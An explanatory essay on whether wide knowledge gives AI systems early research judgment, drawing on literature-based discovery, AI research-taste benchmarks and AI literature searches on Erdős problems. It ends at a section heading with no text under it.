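# Does wide knowledge give AI early research judgment?

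## The claim that wide knowledge brings early research judgment

Research judgment, which many researchers call research taste, is the ability to tell which questions, ideas and approaches are worth pursuing before anyone does the work. Execution is the ability to carry out a project once someone has chosen its question, by writing code, running experiments, proving theorems or analysing results. A scientist needs both, as would an AI system that did research without human direction, but AI might not develop both at the same time.

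One view is that knowledge of many fields and of most of the published literature could give AI research judgment early, although most people who write about AI and research expect judgment to come last. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, hold a great deal of this knowledge in their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and can find more by searching. If a system has absorbed the record of what scientists tried and what resulted, perhaps it can tell good ideas from bad ones well before it can complete a long project.

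### Judgment and execution in one project

In April 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published a project on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from the company's Anthropic Institute, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. A method's score was the share it recovered of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance on its own and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. A team of Claude agents, copies of the model that plan and run work by themselves, recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000 in computing. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

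Most of the agents' work was execution, but they also used judgment to propose hypotheses and decide which to test next. Every experiment ended in a score, so a poor choice wasted one run and the agents could use the result to choose better next time. The people who picked the problem had no such score, so they could not check, in advance or for a long time afterwards, whether weak supervision deserved the effort more than some other open problem.

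*TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure research taste in language models, calls these two levels strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste covers choosing a problem and deciding whether to follow up an anomaly, while tactical taste covers designing experiments and interpreting ambiguous results. In the supervision project, the agents exercised a good deal of tactical taste, but people kept the strategic decisions for themselves.

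### Why most people expect judgment to come last

Anthropic describes research taste and judgment as a human advantage "for now". It counts choosing problems, deciding how much to trust a result, and noticing when an approach is no longer productive as part of this advantage. The company says Claude already matches or beats skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when Claude has to choose the goal.

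The expectation is also common outside AI companies. Schaffner and Torgler argue in *AI shifts scientific excellence from output to judgement*, a 2026 post on a Springer Nature site for researchers, that machines will make papers, code and critiques plentiful and leave accountable judgment scarce. Accountability is partly separate from skill, because somebody has to answer for a choice of direction no matter how good the system that proposed it is.

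Part of the expectation comes from watching careers. At Anthropic, a new engineer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. An experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and only the most senior people decide what a team should build next quarter. AI systems need not develop in the same order. A more serious reason is that feedback on research judgment is slow. The AI researcher Chris Olah points out in *Research Taste Exercises* that testing a research idea often takes months, so researchers find out only a few times a year whether their hunches were any good. Oliver Sourbut's *You can't skip exploration* likewise treats taste as growing out of experience in a domain. If judgment comes from finishing projects, a system that cannot finish them has no obvious way to acquire it.

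Some forecasters build this order into their models. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from a group that forecasts AI progress, divides the automation of AI research into stages. One stage ends when an AI system can replace a company's entire coding staff. The next ends when a system's research taste matches that of the best human researcher. Progress depends on a quantity called research effort:

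research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

In this model, the median human researcher has a taste of 1 and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7, so a set of experiments is worth 3.7 times as much when the better researcher chooses it. The model's makers say that many of its settings are intuitive guesses. The order of the stages is also less rigid than it looks, because the time between full coding automation and top-level taste depends on how good AI taste already is when coding is automated. If taste were already far ahead by then, that time would be close to zero.

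### The argument from breadth

Set out in steps, the contrary argument runs as follows.

1. Much of research judgment consists of judging how new an idea is, recalling whether something like it has failed, and ranking possible directions. All of these draw on knowledge of past work.
2. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, holds more of that past work than any person does.
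3. Each of these judgments is short. A model can deliver one in a single answer, whereas a project takes thousands of steps and nearly all of them have to go right.
4. AI systems master short tasks before long ones.
5. So AI systems could acquire research judgment before they can reliably carry out long projects.

The premise that AI can do short tasks before long ones has firm support, at least in software. Anthropic reports that in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete programming tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later a successor could complete 90-minute tasks, and a year after that another could complete 12-hour tasks.

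Even a small error rate per step can make a long project likely to fail. Suppose a system gets each step right with probability *p*, errors are independent, and any error ruins the project. A project of *n* steps then succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. At *p* = 0.999, the system almost always gets a single verdict right, but it completes a 1,000-step project only 37% of the time and a 5,000-step project less than 1% of the time. These assumptions are too harsh for real agents, which can notice a failed run and try again. But repair works best when failure is visible, as it was in the supervision project, which had a running score.

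The claim is weakest in assuming that judgments are short tasks. A judgment takes seconds to state but may require years of experience. One commenter on the AI Futures forecast suggested that coding ability and research taste might be two ends of a single spectrum, running from small-scale tasks to large-scale ones. On that view, choosing a research direction is a very large task with a brief answer, so if AI learns to do short tasks first, judgment would come last. The claim therefore depends heavily on whether reading can replace those years of experience.

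Sourbut gives a partial yes to that question in another comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The experience behind taste can be indirect, and textbooks or interviews with experts can supply some of it. But Sourbut treats taste as a stock that loses value as the frontier of knowledge moves. Researchers get further from the cases on which they formed their rules of thumb, and they have to run new experiments to keep up. Absorbing the whole literature would then give a one-time boost, though Sourbut says its size is unclear.

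### Who has argued something like it

In *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that automated AI researchers would read every machine-learning paper ever written and form deeper intuitions about the field than any human has. The chapter includes a story from an intern at a leading AI company who kept suggesting experiments to a senior colleague and kept hearing that there was no need to run them, because the colleague could already predict the result.

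The story also counts against the claim, because the senior colleague got that skill from years of trying things out on models. Reading was only one of the sources Aschenbrenner listed for an AI's judgment. The automated researchers would also learn from every experiment their company ran, and developers could train them to predict the outcomes of millions more. Aschenbrenner also did not say that judgment would come first. His chapter is about systems that can already do a researcher's whole job, and in it AI equivalents of junior software engineers arrive earlier.

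The economics blogger Noah Smith separates breadth from judgment more sharply. In *Superintelligence is already here, today*, Smith argues that current AI is superhuman because it can read an entire scientific literature in minutes and be an expert in every subject at once, while a person can master only one or two. That would relieve what Smith calls the burden of knowledge, in which newcomers take longer to reach the frontier of a field as its knowledge grows, and so have less time to learn neighboring fields. Smith is much more doubtful about taste. He suggests that people may already be near the theoretical limit of drawing patterns from sparse data and turning them into intuition, in which case AI might never do much better than a thoughtful human. His example is the mathematician Terence Tao, whose mathematical gifts would not make him remarkably good at choosing where to have lunch.

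Bogdan Ionut Cirstea, who works on automating AI safety research, makes the plainest claim that models already have research taste. In a comment on the AI Futures forecast, Cirstea rated the machine-learning research taste of models then about a year old as "roughly in the range of a PhD student from a top institution", if not higher. To reach that level, the models would need reasonable scaffolding (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) or fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on examples of one task). Elsewhere Cirstea suggests that models may be at human level in coming up with machine-learning research ideas, at a time when they could do software tasks of around four hours. Of the writers covered here, Cirstea comes closest to saying that models' judgment is ahead of their execution, but does not attribute that judgment to wide knowledge.

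Cirstea rested the estimate on three studies. Two compare research ideas written by language models with ideas written by people. The third, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), directly tested judgment by measuring how well language models could predict which of two research ideas would do better in experiments. A system that combined a tool for retrieving papers with a model fine-tuned on 6,000 pairs of ideas beat human experts. Frontier models without the fine-tuning did no better than guessing, even with the same retrieval tool. Fine-tuning had supplied a kind of judgment that general reading had not, so Cirstea's estimate depends mostly on the condition attached to it.

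Anthropic also raises the possibility that taste is just another skill AI systems lack for a while and then acquire, as happened with explaining jokes. Its early evidence is a test in which newer models proposed a better next step than researchers who had taken a detour more often than older ones did. If taste develops this way, wide knowledge plays no special role, and judgment might arrive at any point in the sequence.

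### A weak claim and a strong one

These writers make two different claims about the value of wide knowledge. The weak claim is that breadth supplies good inputs to judgment. A well-read model can list similar earlier work, recall that somebody tried a method and gave up on it, or mention a technique from a neighbouring field, but someone or something else has to weigh what it produces. The strong claim is that breadth supplies the judgment itself, so that a model which has read enough can, without further training or any experience of its own, identify which idea is worth a year's work.

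A librarian could recall every paper relevant to a set of grant proposals and still have no useful opinion about which to fund. Smith's position amounts to the weak claim. Aschenbrenner leans towards the strong claim, but he adds so much training on experimental results that the judgment would no longer come from wide knowledge alone. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why models that have memorised so much had not connected it into discoveries. This is a problem mainly for the strong claim.

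If only the weak claim holds, a laboratory still needs experienced people, or a model trained specifically to judge, to make decisions based on the literature. If the strong claim holds, judgment should improve more or less by itself as models read more.

### Three predictions

If wide knowledge brings research judgment, broad models should judge research better than narrow ones. A fair test would hold model size fixed and vary only how many fields the training text covers, because broad models also tend to be larger and better at reasoning. Researchers can rarely run this test. They usually compare a general frontier model with a model fine-tuned for judging. If the fine-tuned model does better, that is evidence against the strong claim but not against the weak one, because the fine-tuned model usually started as a broad model. Wen and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a general-purpose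 model from OpenAI.

If the strong claim is true, giving a model more literature should also improve its novelty verdicts, meaning its final decisions on how new ideas are. This is easier to test, since researchers can put the same question to the same model with and without search results. But search may help a model find prior work (earlier publications that contain an idea or part of it) without improving its verdicts, a result that only the weak claim predicts.

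Finally, if the claim is right, scores on judging should rise before the ability to complete long projects does. This is hard to test because the two abilities have no common scale. Nobody can say whether picking the better of two proposals 60% of the time is ahead of or behind finishing a twelve-hour programming task. One way around this is to compare when models matched experts at judging with when they matched them at carrying out projects. The result will depend on which experts and projects are chosen, and even a clear lead for judgment would not show that wide knowledge caused it, since a general gain in reasoning could have the same effect.

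### How experiments score judgment

In most experiments on research judgment, a judge sees two items and picks the better one. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's pick matches the reference answer. Guessing gives 50%, so a score of 60% is only 10 points above chance. The highest achievable accuracy is usually below 100%, because experts disagree with one another.

TASTE, a benchmark that Anthropic released in August 2026, shows both limits. It contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the correct answer for each pair is the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. The best model scored 60%. Anthropic estimates that experienced researchers would score 77%, so the model is a little over a third of the way from guessing (50%) to human agreement. Luck also matters with so few pairs. The standard error is about five percentage points, so 60% is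 only about two standard errors above chance.

Expert preference is a measurable proxy for research quality. Every such experiment needs a proxy because nobody can observe the worth of a research direction directly, and the choice of proxy can determine whether the AI or the experts score higher. Wen and colleagues judged answers against experimental results. On ideas in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, their system scored 64.4% and the human experts scored 48.9%, no better than chance. Matching the experts on that test would not have shown good judgment. Researchers score higher than the AI in TASTE, but their own preferences define the right answer there, so a model that disagreed with them for good reasons would be marked wrong.

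A third way to test research judgment is to compare it with citations. *TastyBench* ranks 38 papers on reinforcement learning by citation velocity, the rate at which they gathered citations in the months after publication, and compares that ranking with one derived from a model's choices between pairs of papers. Several leading models of late 2025 did badly. It is hard to tell what this shows about their taste, because citation rates may partly reflect famous authors or large computing budgets, and the test had no human comparison. The test also included only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it cannot show whether a model recognises an idea that will fail.

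Another problem is leakage, where a model's training data contains the answers to the test. A model that has seen a paper's results can pick the winning idea from memory. Wen and colleagues therefore tested on 1,585 pairs published after the cut-off date of their base model's training data. Their system scored 77% on the full set and 63.6% on a further set of unpublished ideas, which may simply have been harder to tell apart. The wording of a test item can also reveal the answer, since introductions and methods sections often hint at how an experiment turned out. *TastyBench* therefore uses short summaries with the results removed.

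Leakage is a particular problem for the argument from breadth, because a model trained on nearly everything has also been trained on most of the answers. With old papers, good recall and good judgment can produce the same score. Papers published after the training cut-off separate the two, but the model's knowledge is already slightly out of date for them.

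## Connections between distant fields

Wide knowledge could matter to research because facts that are useful together are often known in different fields. Nutrition researchers may know that a food changes the blood in some way, while specialists in a disease know that the same change would help their patients. If the two groups don't read each other's journals, nobody notices that the food might treat the disease. Someone who had read both could notice it without doing an experiment.

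Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, built a method on this idea in the 1980s. Researchers have had about forty years to check its results, much longer than they have had to check those of any language model.

### Swanson's method

Researchers now call the method literature-based discovery. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, published facts imply a possible connection between A and C, even if no publication links the two. Swanson called this "undiscovered public knowledge".

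His first example, from 1986, was about Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes until the skin turns pale and numb. *EpiphaNet*, a paper about a later discovery tool, retraces the search.

1. Swanson started with articles on Raynaud's (C). A few reported that patients had unusually thick blood and stiff red blood cells.
2. He took these properties of the blood as B and looked for articles about them whose titles did not mention Raynaud's.
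3. Some of those articles reported that fish oil in the diet (A) made blood thinner and red cells more flexible.
4. Fish oil might therefore help people with Raynaud's.

Swanson also had to show that the link was missing from the literature. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) explains that the test was whether articles in either literature cited the other, and whether any paper cited both. This test covers only the printed record, so it would miss a doctor who had thought of fish oil years earlier but never written it down.

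The chain also does not prove that A affects C. Thick blood might accompany Raynaud's without causing the attacks, or fish oil might thin the blood too little to matter. Swanson and his colleague Neil Smalheiser, a pediatrics researcher, said they aimed to point out associations that might deserve investigation.

By 1996, Swanson and Smalheiser had seven examples of connections between distant fields. One connected magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven separate intermediate links, and more than 12 research groups later reported either low magnesium in migraine patients or improvement when patients took supplements. Another was an indirect link suggesting that the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin could worsen the thinking of patients with Alzheimer's disease, although studies had suggested that it might protect against the disease.

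Swanson and Smalheiser also wrote a program, Arrowsmith, to do some of the searching. Given one set of article titles about A and another about C, it listed the words that appeared in both, leaving out about 5,000 words too common to be informative. An expert then had to decide which of the remaining words pointed to a real connection. They thought the ambiguity of ordinary language was a serious obstacle to automating more of the work.

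Language models have largely removed that obstacle. They can recognise that two fields describe the same process in different words, whereas Arrowsmith relied on shared terms such as "viscosity". Models can also start from any field. Older systems often relied on fixed medical vocabularies, which, according to *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025), restricted them to subjects those vocabularies covered well.

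### What later tests found

A clinical trial soon tested the fish-oil hypothesis. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports on 32 patients who took either fish-oil or olive-oil capsules every day. The researchers exposed them to cold and measured how long an attack took to begin. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47.

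The benefit appeared in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs by itself, but not in those whose Raynaud's accompanied another disease. Among the primary patients who had an attack in the first test, attempts to trigger one at a later visit failed in five of 11 on fish oil and one of nine on olive oil. With groups this small, a different response from one or two people would have noticeably changed the comparison. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, Swanson (1989) still cited an early report of the trial as support for his method.

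Later evidence did little to strengthen the case. *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009) pooled randomised trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, including three of essential fatty acids, the group of nutrients that includes fish oil. It found no significant differences for any of the nutritional supplements, but most of the 20 trials it covered were old and of poor quality. A 2025 review, *Cold responses and hormonal echoes*, still cites the 1989 trial to support its statement that fish oil may reduce the severity of symptoms. Swanson's best-known hypothesis was worth testing, but nobody has settled whether it is true.

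Critics also dispute how new the link between fish oil and Raynaud's was. Kostoff, Block and colleagues (2007), in *Literature-Related Discovery*, point to a 1984 paper entitled "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease". Doctors often class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease, so the link may already have been published under that broader name. Kostoff and colleagues also doubt that so many people could have studied fish oil and blood without any of them thinking of Raynaud's. Their position is a little awkward, because their own list of potential discoveries for the disease includes fish oil.

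To produce that list of about 130 entries, the team manually reviewed roughly 270,000 phrases, or about 2,000 for each entry. They had dropped Swanson's statistical filters, which favoured terms that were unusually frequent or that connected to the disease in several ways, because they thought the filters removed good candidates. This meant far more reading, and the entries were still hypotheses that had not yet been tested in the laboratory or clinic. As of 2007, Kostoff and colleagues knew of no major benefit from two decades of such searches.

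The field struggled partly because it had few ways to measure success. Bekhuis (2006), in *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, observed that developers nearly always tested a new system by checking whether it could reproduce Swanson's early results. Kostoff and colleagues suspected that knowing the answer had steered one such replication. A language model would have the same advantage, since its training data almost certainly covers Swanson's work. Bekhuis suggested a fairer test in which a system gets only the literature up to some date and is checked for whether it finds connections that researchers confirmed later.

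### Why specialists miss connections

Smith hopes AI will relieve what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. This burden helps to explain why such gaps exist, because people respond to it by training for longer and specialising.

The ages of successful innovators fit this account. *Great Inventions Come Later in Life*, a National Bureau of Economic Research summary of Jones's work, reports that the average age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors made their breakthroughs rose by five or six years over a century. After adjustment for nationality and field, the rise was about eight years. The age at which people receive their first patent shows a similar trend.

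Specialising also changes whose work a researcher reads. *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* describes how specialists join communities that work on similar topics, in similar ways and from a similar viewpoint. Two such communities can each have half of the answer to a problem but no reason to talk to each other.

AI models are not limited in the same way by how much one person can read, because a single training run covers every field. If connections go unmade mainly because nobody has read about both subjects, models should find a great many. But Kostoff and colleagues give another reason why two subjects may never have been linked in print, which is that linking them seems to have little value. Reading more widely turns up both kinds of gap, and a reader still has to tell them apart.

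### Unusual combinations in published papers

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2013), a study of 17.9 million papers, gives some idea of when unusual combinations succeed. It compared how often each pair of journals appeared together in papers' reference lists with how often the pair would appear if citations were shuffled at random. Pairs that appeared more often than expected by chance counted as conventional, and those that appeared less often counted as novel.

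Each paper then received two scores. The median pairing measures how conventional most of the paper's references are, and the 10th-percentile pairing shows whether it also contains some unusual combinations. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations eight years after publication.

| Bulk of the references | Hit rate with some unusual pairings | Hit rate without |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional than most papers | 9.11% | 5.82% |
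| Less conventional than most papers | 5.33% | 2.05% |

Papers with unusual pairings and a very conventional core were the most likely to be hits. Without that core, papers with unusual pairings were hits about as often as the average paper. Swanson's fish-oil argument somewhat resembles the successful papers, since it connects two sets of well-established findings through one unfamiliar step.

Unusual pairings appeared in 49.7% of papers with three or more authors, compared with 36.1% of papers with one. Uzzi and colleagues suggest that teams help scientists cope with the burden of knowledge, since each member can bring deep knowledge of a different area. A model with broad knowledge might help someone working alone in the same way.

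These figures are much weaker evidence about pairings that a machine picks at random. Every combination in the study had already passed human judgment, because a scientist thought it worth pursuing, completed the work and got it published. The study left out combinations that scientists briefly considered and dropped. Citations are also only a proxy for quality, and the study cannot show that adding an unusual reference would improve a paper.

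### Patel's question

Marginal Revolution's *Dwarkesh's Question* quotes a challenge to AI from Dwarkesh Patel that takes almost exactly Swanson's form. Patel said that models had not made "a single new connection that has led to a discovery", despite all they had memorised. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice that two different things cause the same symptom and see a possible cure. The blogger who posted the question had joked in 2023 that the models probably had made such connections and "we just haven't asked them", but had since become less sure.

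Gwern Branwen's *LLM Daydreaming* offers two explanations for why a language model may fail to make discoveries from what it knows. The first is that its weights are frozen after training, so it cannot learn from its own attempts. The second is that a model works only on the prompt it receives, while a person's mind keeps working without a task and sometimes produces ideas unrelated to what the person was doing. A model may therefore know two ideas that together would make a discovery but never connect them, because no prompt has mentioned both.

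Branwen's remedy is a background program that picks two pieces of stored knowledge at random and asks a model to find a non-obvious connection between them. A second model scores the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The program adds results that score well to the stored knowledge, so they can appear in later pairs.

The proposal assumes that recognising a good idea is easier than having one. That may be true of puns, but research ideas are harder to assess. Wen and colleagues found that frontier models without special training could not tell which of two research ideas would do better in experiments, which casts doubt on whether a model could act as Branwen's critic.

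Branwen recognises a related danger, that a search through enough combinations will eventually find bad ideas that the critic wrongly approves, which would then enter the store and shape later ideas. The search would also use a lot of computing, since almost all combinations are useless. Branwen's rough guess, based on how human minds seem to work, is that the background search could use up to about 20 times as much computing as the ordinary work. Limiting the search to facts that look relevant would use less, but it might exclude the distant connections the search is meant to find.

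### Fifty million pairs

The number of possible pairs among *n* concepts is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Ten thousand concepts, a small number for all of science, form about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion groups of three. Doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Swanson and Smalheiser wrote in 1996 that the number of possible connections grows much faster than the literature.

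A person who spent one minute on each of the 50 million pairs would need about 400 years of full-time work. At one cent a pair, a model could go through them all for $500,000. A large laboratory could afford that, so the main obstacle is now accuracy rather than speed.

Suppose that 50 of 50 million pairs lead to something worthwhile, and that the critic approves all 50 but also wrongly approves 1% of the others. It would then pass about 500,000 worthless pairs, and only one approved pair in 10,000 would be any good. For half of its approvals to be right, the critic could wrongly approve no more than one worthless pair in a million.

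The one-in-a-million figure is invented, and nobody knows the true rate. If good connections were a hundred times as common, about 1% of the same critic's approvals would be correct, which might be tolerable if the connections are easy to test. Breadth can also help the critic, since knowledge of both fields may include a fact that rules a connection out. But breadth adds candidates much faster than it helps narrow them down. Models already tend to propose connections between fields when asked for research ideas, so a shortage of candidates probably isn't what limits them.

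### Discoveries in 2025 and 2026

Patel's question assumed that AI had made no discoveries, which is no longer true. In May 2025 FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, announced that its AI system Robin had found a possible treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to clear debris. It suggested drugs that might do this, and people tested them on cells in the laboratory. Robin then analysed the results and chose more drugs to try. One of these, ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, helped the cells clear debris.

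This is very close to Swanson's pattern, with ripasudil as A, the clearing of debris as B and the eye disease as C. The researchers chose the disease, and Robin chose the mechanism and the drugs. An effect on cells is still far from a treatment that works in patients. FutureHouse said that nobody had proposed the drug for this disease before, but the argument over fish oil shows how hard it is to be sure of that.

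In the same month, Google DeepMind announced a mathematical result from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and revise computer programs. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method that the mathematician Volker Strassen published in 1969. People chose the problem and supplied a program that scored every attempt. AlphaEvolve kept the attempts that scored well and used the models to improve them. This resembles Branwen's loop, except that the critic is a reliable calculation instead of another model. AI has since gone much further in mathematics, including in long proof projects where a program also checks for mistakes.

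Choosing the problem made both searches far smaller. 10,000 concepts form about 50 million pairs, but only 9,999 of those pairs include the chosen problem, C. A critic that wrongly approves 1% of these would pass about 100 bad candidates, few enough for a laboratory to test. People could choose macular degeneration without searching all 50 million pairs because they already knew that the disease was common and needed better treatments.

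## Finding earlier work on an idea

A connection between two fields is a discovery only if nobody has published it before, and Kostoff and colleagues doubted that the link between fish oil and Raynaud's was new. Wide knowledge should help more with finding earlier work than with any other part of research judgment. Once somebody finds the right paper, other people in the field can check whether it already made the connection.

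### Recall and search

A model can recall prior work from its weights, or it can use a search tool and read what comes back.

Training tends to give a model a good grasp of ideas that appear in many texts, but a poor grasp of the title, authors and date of a rarely cited paper. A model working from memory may therefore give a plausible reference to a paper that doesn't exist. *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2025) cites a 2024 finding that models without a search tool made up 78% to 90% of the papers they cited.

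Newer models invent references less often. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of reports on OpenAI's model, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes that GPT-5 rarely invented references, and even those it did invent could lead to real and useful papers. When he complained about one invented reference, the model gave him a highly relevant paper but got its authors' names wrong.

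Models can also recall an idea without its source. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several bad arguments, including a false claim that one of them had already asked the question on an online forum, it produced an elegant proof of half the answer. The researchers worked out the other half themselves, then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had posted the full result nearly three years earlier, and that GPT-5's proof was the same as his. When they later asked GPT-5 Pro, a stronger version, for any information about the question, it named Alon's paper. They had first asked only for an answer, not for earlier work, and GPT-5's response included no warning that the proof might not be new.

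Search largely solves the problem of invented references, because the papers a search engine returns exist. It also finds papers that appeared after the model's training ended. But a search engine that matches keywords will miss a paper that describes the same idea in other words. Its index may leave out old or informal documents, and the relevant finding may be a single remark in a paper about something else.

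### Published answers to "open" problems

The best-known test of AI literature search involves the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, who left more than a thousand of them scattered across papers and letters. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University was browsing the site and thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. According to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, in the past he would have searched Google for a solution, but this time he asked ChatGPT.

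The problem comes from a 100-page paper with about 700 citations, so searching them by hand for the answer would have taken a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's page. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, a mathematician working at OpenAI, then gave GPT-5 every open problem on the site, each time with the same instruction to search the internet for a solution even though the site called the problem open. The model found published solutions to ten problems and notable partial results on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no invented references, although GPT-5 sometimes overstated partial progress.

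Some of these papers would have been very hard to find with an ordinary search. The paper that settles problem 515 never mentions Erdős or his question. It proves a more general theorem about subharmonic functions, and to see that it applies, a reader has to know that the logarithm of the function in Erdős's problem is subharmonic. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated.

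For problem 750, GPT-5 had to add a step of its own, an easy deduction that a search engine could not have made. Part of the problem calls for a large set of points in a network with no links between them. GPT-5 found a paper showing that, among any *m* points of a certain network, at least (1 − ε)*m* can be split into two groups with no links inside either group. It then deduced that the larger group must contain at least (1 − ε)*m*/2 points, which is as many as the problem requires.

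Sellke had described the problems as "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. But Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Nusca (2025) reports in *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" meant only that he personally knew of no paper with a solution. Weil's post was gone within days. Bloom still thought the literature search was impressive enough without exaggeration.

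### New solutions and rediscoveries

A larger study soon showed how hard it is to separate new solutions from old ones. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI system for mathematical research, on all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers as possibly correct. Human reviewers reached a clear verdict on 200 of these and found that 137 were wrong. Another 50 were correct but answered a version of the question that Erdős hadn't meant, which left 13 correct answers to the questions he had meant.

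| What Aletheia did | Problems |
|---|---|
| Found a published solution | 5 |
| Produced a solution that people later found in the literature | 4 |
| Produced the first known solution | 2 |
| Produced the first known solution to part of a problem | 2 |

Aletheia produced its own solution to eight problems, in whole or in part, but four of those solutions turned out not to be new. Feng and colleagues had at one point counted nine new solutions. The count fell as more experts looked, always because they found earlier literature rather than a mathematical error. Feng and colleagues found checking for earlier work harder than checking the proofs. They warn of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without crediting it.

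Some of the earlier solutions were in unlikely places. A 1981 paper had settled problem 1089 in an offhand remark, apparently without its authors noticing. Problem 397 was a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team.

Problem 333 shows that the task people give a model matters. Aletheia found the published solution in early December. On Christmas morning, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and a friend had used GPT-5.2 for what they believed was the first fully autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) recounts that within hours another user pointed to a 1977 paper in which Erdős had resolved the problem himself. Barreto then asked everyone on the site to put more effort into searching the literature.

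Terence Tao started a public wiki to track AI work on these problems, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counts its entries up to the end of June 2026. AI had helped search the literature on 77 problems. It had also worked with little human help on 57 problems, possibly including some of those 77, for which nobody had found comparable earlier work. For 24 problems, people found comparable earlier work only after AI had produced its result. If the groups of 57 and 24 don't overlap, later searches found earlier work for about 30% of the results that had looked new. This figure is rough because the wiki's entries are selective and include partial and incorrect results.

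New results have also become much more important. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous claim from 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points on a plane. An earlier solution is less likely to go unnoticed for a problem this well known than for an obscure one. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes many of the Erdős problems that AI solved as obscure and forgotten until Bloom's website made them popular, with this conjecture and two others as exceptions.

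Experts miss earlier work too, even their own. Martin Hairer, a Fields medalist, contributed a supposedly unpublished problem to a test of AI mathematics called First Proof. Scientific American reports that he had overlooked a partial proof in an archived copy of his website. As late as October 2026, *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of unsolved problems for testing AI, had to drop a problem because the answer was already in the literature.

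### What a failed search is worth

After Sawhney and Sellke's success, Bloom, Tao and others began to post searches that had found nothing. Sawhney and Sellke call such a result a "soft certificate" that a solution is unlikely to be in print. How much it is worth depends on how good the search is. Let *q* be the chance that a published solution exists and *s* the chance that the search would find it. After a failed search, the chance that one exists is

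*q*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *qs*)

Suppose *q* is 30%. A failed search lowers the chance to about 8% if the search finds four out of five existing solutions, but only to about 18% if it finds half of them. Nobody knows *s* for mathematics as a whole. No search can find work that people never published, which includes many failed attempts.

Gupta and Pruthi's experiments give a rough idea of *s* for research on language models, though they used models from 2024. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o disguise each of 480 papers as a new research proposal, then measured how often GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected the copying under three conditions.

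| What the model could use | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Its memory | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A search of Semantic Scholar, a database of papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The original paper | 88.8% | 89.0% |

GPT-4o's memory score was probably better because it had written the disguised proposals. Both models usually recognised the copying when given the original, so their main difficulty was finding the original. If they recognised copying just as often when a search returned the original, the search found about 58% of the originals for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Every proposal in the test was a copy, so the test could not measure false alarms.

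Commercial and specialist tools did worse. On a smaller set of 36 proposals, neither Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that universities use, nor OpenScholar, an AI system with a database of 45 million papers, detected any copying.

### Old ideas that passed as new

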